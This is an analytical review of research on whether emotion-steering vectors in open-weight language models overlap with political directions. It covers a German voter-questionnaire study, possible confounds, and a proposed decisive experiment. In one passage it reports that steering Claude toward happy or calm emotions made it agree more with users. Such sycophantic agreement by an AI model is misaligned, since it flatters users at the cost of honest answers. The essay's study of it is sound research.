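No published study appears to report a cosine between an emotion vector and a political direction. The closest result is in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), which represents each concept by a group of directions instead of one. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B-IT, the ten main directions for sentiment and the ten for politics had an overlap of about 0.28, compared with about 0.53 between abortion and LGBTQ rights.

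The paper calls the sentiment and political spaces nearly orthogonal, but their overlap of 0.28 is far above what random spaces would give. If overlap means the average squared cosine, two random ten-dimensional spaces in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would overlap by about 10/2,304, or 0.004. Uneven variance would raise this chance value by an unknown amount. Two unrelated concepts would have been a better comparison than two social issues that divide people along similar lines.

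The overlap also has no sign, so it cannot show whether positive sentiment lies toward the left or the right. The paper provides some evidence that the two concepts can be separated. Steering with the part of the sentiment space outside the political space raised the share of choices matching only the intended sentiment from 27 to 36 percent.

### Emotion steering on a German voter questionnaire

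The most direct evidence of influence comes from *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (ICML 2026 workshop). Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered language models along emotion vectors and had them answer the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voter-advice questionnaire. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes a set of 30 to 40 political propositions, or theses, before each major election (*MÖVE*, 2026). Voters can agree, disagree or stay neutral on each thesis, and the tool ranks the parties by the percentage match between their answers and the voter's.

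Steering Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 toward pleasant emotions moved its answers to individual theses to the left, and steering it toward unpleasant emotions moved them to the right. But the ranking of the parties stayed essentially the same in all 84 steered conditions. Hollbeck and colleagues conclude that the bias affects concrete policy questions rather than partisan identity.

The other two models could hardly show an effect because their answers rarely changed. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer regardless of steering on 89 percent of the theses, and Gemma-2-9B-IT on 95 percent. If the questionnaire had 38 theses, like recent editions for federal elections, steering changed Qwen's answers on only four theses and Gemma's on two. Mistral was the only model whose answers varied enough and whose emotion vectors passed the team's preliminary check.

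The researchers also extracted a vector for the contrast between deontological reasoning, which judges actions by duties and rules, and consequentialist reasoning, which judges them by outcomes. In Mistral, steering with this vector changed answers to moral scenarios in the predicted direction, with a slope of −0.50 per scenario (p = 0.011) and a correlation of −0.97 between steering strength and moral stance, but it did not shift answers on either political test. In Gemma, it had no effect even on the moral scenarios.

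The moral vector is a partial control. It changed Mistral's answers to moral questions but not to political ones, so steering can change the model's answers without affecting its politics. Vectors for unrelated concepts, matched in length to the emotion vectors, would be a stronger control, because the moral vector may have disturbed the model less than the emotion vectors did. The team's abstract reports the direction of the emotion effects but not their size.

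### Politics or a tendency to agree

Steering can move a model left on a questionnaire without changing its politics if it makes the model more inclined to agree and most of the statements are left-wing proposals. This is plausible because steering Claude toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it agree more with users. Language models also tend strongly toward yes or no on political questions. When models voted on 48 Swiss referenda in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), two of them voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, whichever side the proposals favored.

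The two explanations make different predictions for theses that state right-wing proposals. More agreement would move those answers to the right, while a political shift would move them to the left. To separate the effects, researchers can code each thesis as s = 1 if agreeing is the left-wing answer and s = −1 if it is the right-wing one, and fit

change in agreement = a + b·s

where a is the general tendency to agree and b is the political shift. Suppose that a pleasant emotion raises agreement by 0.30 on left-wing theses and lowers it by 0.10 on right-wing ones. Then a + b = 0.30 and a − b = −0.10, so a = 0.10 and b = 0.20. Both effects are present, but the political one is larger.

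If a model only became more agreeable, its average shift to the left would be a times the average of s. With 22 left-wing and 16 right-wing theses, the average of s is 6/38, or 0.16, so even a large rise in agreement would cause only a small apparent shift. A model that starts left of center may also agree with most left-wing theses already, which leaves more room for agreement to rise on right-wing ones. A rise in agreement alone could therefore explain the result in Mistral only if the questionnaire were more lopsided. Reporting the shift separately for left-wing and right-wing theses would settle this without new experiments.

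*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found a similar general tendency in people. A chatbot that argued from moral duties made participants more deontological, which made them respond more negatively to every policy tested. If the experiment had tested only left-wing policies, this would have looked like a shift to the right.

### Wording and the number of models

Steering toward a pleasant emotion could also make a model favor theses that sound pleasant. A proposal to support families or protect the climate uses more pleasant words than one to limit benefits or deport offenders. If left-wing theses sound more pleasant on average, this steering would move answers to the left even if the model represents no link between emotion and ideology. Adding a rating of each thesis's emotional tone to the regression would partly control for this, but rewriting the theses to change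 their tone would be more convincing.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) gives an example of such rewriting. It starts with survey questions free of partisan terms, then varies politically associated words while keeping the substance the same. In a separate condition, it builds a political assumption into the question. For multiple-choice questions, the paper treats the effect as a difference in agreement rather than purely a change in policy stance. The same caution applies to emotion steering on theses with fixed wording.

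Having only one responsive model is a harder limitation to overcome. Mistral's political result could be particular to Mistral, since steering effects do not always carry over between models. For example, the moral vector changed Mistral's answers to moral scenarios but not Gemma's. Language could also matter, because the Wahl-O-Mat is in German and models sometimes give different political answers in different languages. In the Swiss study, consistency across languages ranged from 50 to 98 percent.

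A test may still be possible in Qwen and Gemma despite their fixed answers, because the probabilities of a model's answers can change while its most likely answer stays the same. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) gave fine-tuned models the Wahl-O-Mat in German and read the probability of each option from the first token of the answer. It also reversed the order of the options to cancel any preference for the first one. This measure would show a fall in the probability of "agree" from 0.99 to 0.90, even though the most likely answer would still be "agree".

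### Why party rankings may stay put

The stable party rankings do not require a separate representation of partisan identity. The Wahl-O-Mat gives a party two points when its answer matches the voter's, one when the answers are a step apart, and none when they are opposite. With 38 equally weighted theses, the maximum is 76 points.

Suppose a model changes its answer from neutral to agree on a thesis that one party supports and another opposes. The first party gains a point and the second loses one, so the gap between them changes by 2/76, or 2.6 percentage points. Overturning a 15-percentage-point lead would take six such changes, all in favor of the same party. Steering could therefore shift several answers to the left without changing the ranking. Reporting each party's percentage match would show whether the left-wing parties gained.

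Zhang's results further support Hollbeck and colleagues' interpretation, since Zhang's political directions transferred well to detecting bias but less well to simulated voting. In both studies, however, the measure that steering affected less was also the coarser one.

### Where a link could come from

If pleasant emotions do move a model to the left, the most likely cause is associations in its training data. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences and asked seven models what sentiment each sentence expressed toward the person named. They did this in six languages and collected nearly 25 million answers. Because only the names changed, any difference between politicians had to come from the names.

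The models rated the sentences as more favorable to politicians of the left, center-left and center, and less favorable to those of the right and far right. The bias was stronger in larger models, and in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. It largely disappeared when the researchers replaced the real names with invented ones matched to each politician's gender, birth year and country, so it came mostly from what the models had learned about the politicians. The models still scored women's names slightly more favorably than men's, which may account for part of the remaining difference.

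The sign matches the result in Mistral, and one of the seven models tested was a Mistral model. But the far left was not among the groups that models consistently favored, so the pattern is not a steady trend from left to right. Dislike of politicians at the extremes could explain part of this pattern.

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) present a method for comparing such associations with people's in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*. They collect the words that people or models associate with a cue word, link the words into a network, and simulate how activating one word spreads to others. They find similarities and differences between people and models across gender, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and political party. Applying the method to party names and emotion words could show whether a model's associations are stronger than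 those of the people whose writing it learned from.

Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all language-model agents, in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*. The 943 conservative-leaning agents used more toxic language than the 7,185 liberal-leaning ones. However, most agents start from a written personality, so the difference may reflect how those personalities were written rather than a link between political leaning and toxicity inside the model.

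In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026), fear was the most common emotion in news articles about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. It was especially common in right-leaning articles, at about 43 to 47 percent in two of the comparisons. Anger was also higher in some right-leaning coverage. A model trained on such articles could learn to associate fear with the right. But the labels may explain part of the pattern, since an article's tone can influence which political leaning a person or model assigns to it.

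### Emotion that does not follow left and right

Other data suggest that political emotion depends more on the issue and the opponent than on whether the person posting is on the left or right. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) compared toxic posts from both sides on the same issues and found broadly similar emotions. Anger was usually the most common, often appearing in a third to over two-fifths of the posts, followed by fear and disgust. Foreign policy and violent crime produced more fear than other issues did. A model trained on these posts would be more likely to link emotions to topics than to the left or right.

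*Affective Polarization across European Parliaments* (2025) found that members of governing coalitions spoke more negatively about the opposition than about their own side in five of six countries, all but Denmark. Opposition members likewise spoke more negatively about the government than about their own side in every country except France. When a left-wing government replaces a right-wing one, the two sides swap roles, so over many years this negativity could largely cancel out along a left-right direction.

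Emotional intensity can also accompany extreme views on either side. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) analyzed what people wrote to chatbots around the time the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election. US users' messages became more opinionated, emotional and ideologically extreme at the same time, but comparable conversations elsewhere did not.

A left-right direction would miss emotional intensity that rises toward both political extremes. If intensity is 1 for strongly left-wing texts, 0 for centrist ones and 1 for strongly right-wing ones, its correlation with left-right position is zero. One feature in Tam's sparse autoencoder fits this pattern. It responded to high-conflict rhetoric, and its thirty strongest examples were split 16 to 14 between the parties.

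Political extremity and hostility can also move in opposite directions. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) examined millions of comments from Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, enough to move a typical author into the most extreme 30 percent of their own side. Over the same period, toxicity fell enough to move a typical comment to about the 20th percentile. Comments probably written with a language model tended to echo the post they answered, but in a calmer tone. Political position and emotional tone can therefore vary separately in text, even if they often occur together.

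### A study that would settle the question

A decisive study needs texts in which emotion and political position vary independently. Researchers could start with arguments for both sides of 40 issues and rewrite each one in several emotional tones, including calm and neutral versions. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) found that GPT-4o can reliably change an argument's emotional tone while preserving its meaning. People with different political views should check the emotion and political position of each text, because making an argument angrier may also make it more extreme. Some texts should be moderate, so that researchers can extract a direction for extremity as well as one for left versus right.

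The researchers would then compute difference-of-means directions for emotion and politics from the residual stream, at the same layers and token positions. They should also extract emotion vectors from nonpolitical stories and a political direction from lawmakers' names. If the cosine between an emotion direction and the political direction is high for the rewritten arguments but falls to near zero when the directions come from separate material, shared content probably caused it. The report should include ordinary and whitened cosines, agreement between split halves, and the cosines for about fifty unrelated concepts. The researchers could also score the nonpolitical stories with the political probe and check whether the score depends on the story's emotion.

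To test whether emotion steering changes political positions, each thesis needs a mirrored version, such as "The minimum wage should rise" and "The minimum wage should stay as it is". A more agreeable model agrees more with both versions, while a model that has moved left agrees more with only the first. The study should present the answer options in both orders, record their probabilities, and use steering strengths that leave the text coherent. Control vectors should have the same length as the emotion vectors. The study should also test whether political steering changes emotion. Tam reports that it changes the emotional register of a text, but does not measure the change. The study could measure it by applying a political direction on nonpolitical prompts and scoring the replies for emotion.

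A further step would show whether the influence passes through a shared direction. If p is the political direction, scaled to length 1, the researchers can remove it from an emotion vector,

v′ = v − (v · p)p

and steer again. With a cosine of 0.10, v′ is only 0.5 percent shorter than v, so it should be almost as strong in every other respect. The team should confirm that v′ still changes the emotional tone, because such removals can have side effects. When Kuli removed half of the component that the emotion directions shared, steering toward anger worked better but steering toward surprise worked worse.

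| Explanation | Cosine | Mirrored theses | Effect of v′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | beyond the unrelated concepts | answers move to one side | much weaker than that of v |
| Link made in later layers | no higher than for unrelated concepts | answers move to one side | about the same |
| Tendency to agree | either | agreement rises on both versions | about the same |
| Pleasant wording | either | answers favor the warmer version | about the same |

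The study also needs more theses than the Wahl-O-Mat offers. Suppose agreement runs from −1 to 1, and the political shift varies between theses with a standard deviation of 0.5. Detecting an average shift of 0.10 with 80 percent power then requires

n = (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.10)² = 196 thesis pairs

With 38 theses, the smallest shift the study could reliably detect would be about 0.23. Adding more theses cannot make up for testing too few models. If emotion steering had no consistent political effect, six independent models would all shift in the same direction about 3 percent of the time (2/2⁶), so six models from different developers is a reasonable minimum. A null result would be informative if the confidence interval for the average shift excluded any shift large enough to matter. The researchers should set that threshold before running the experiment.
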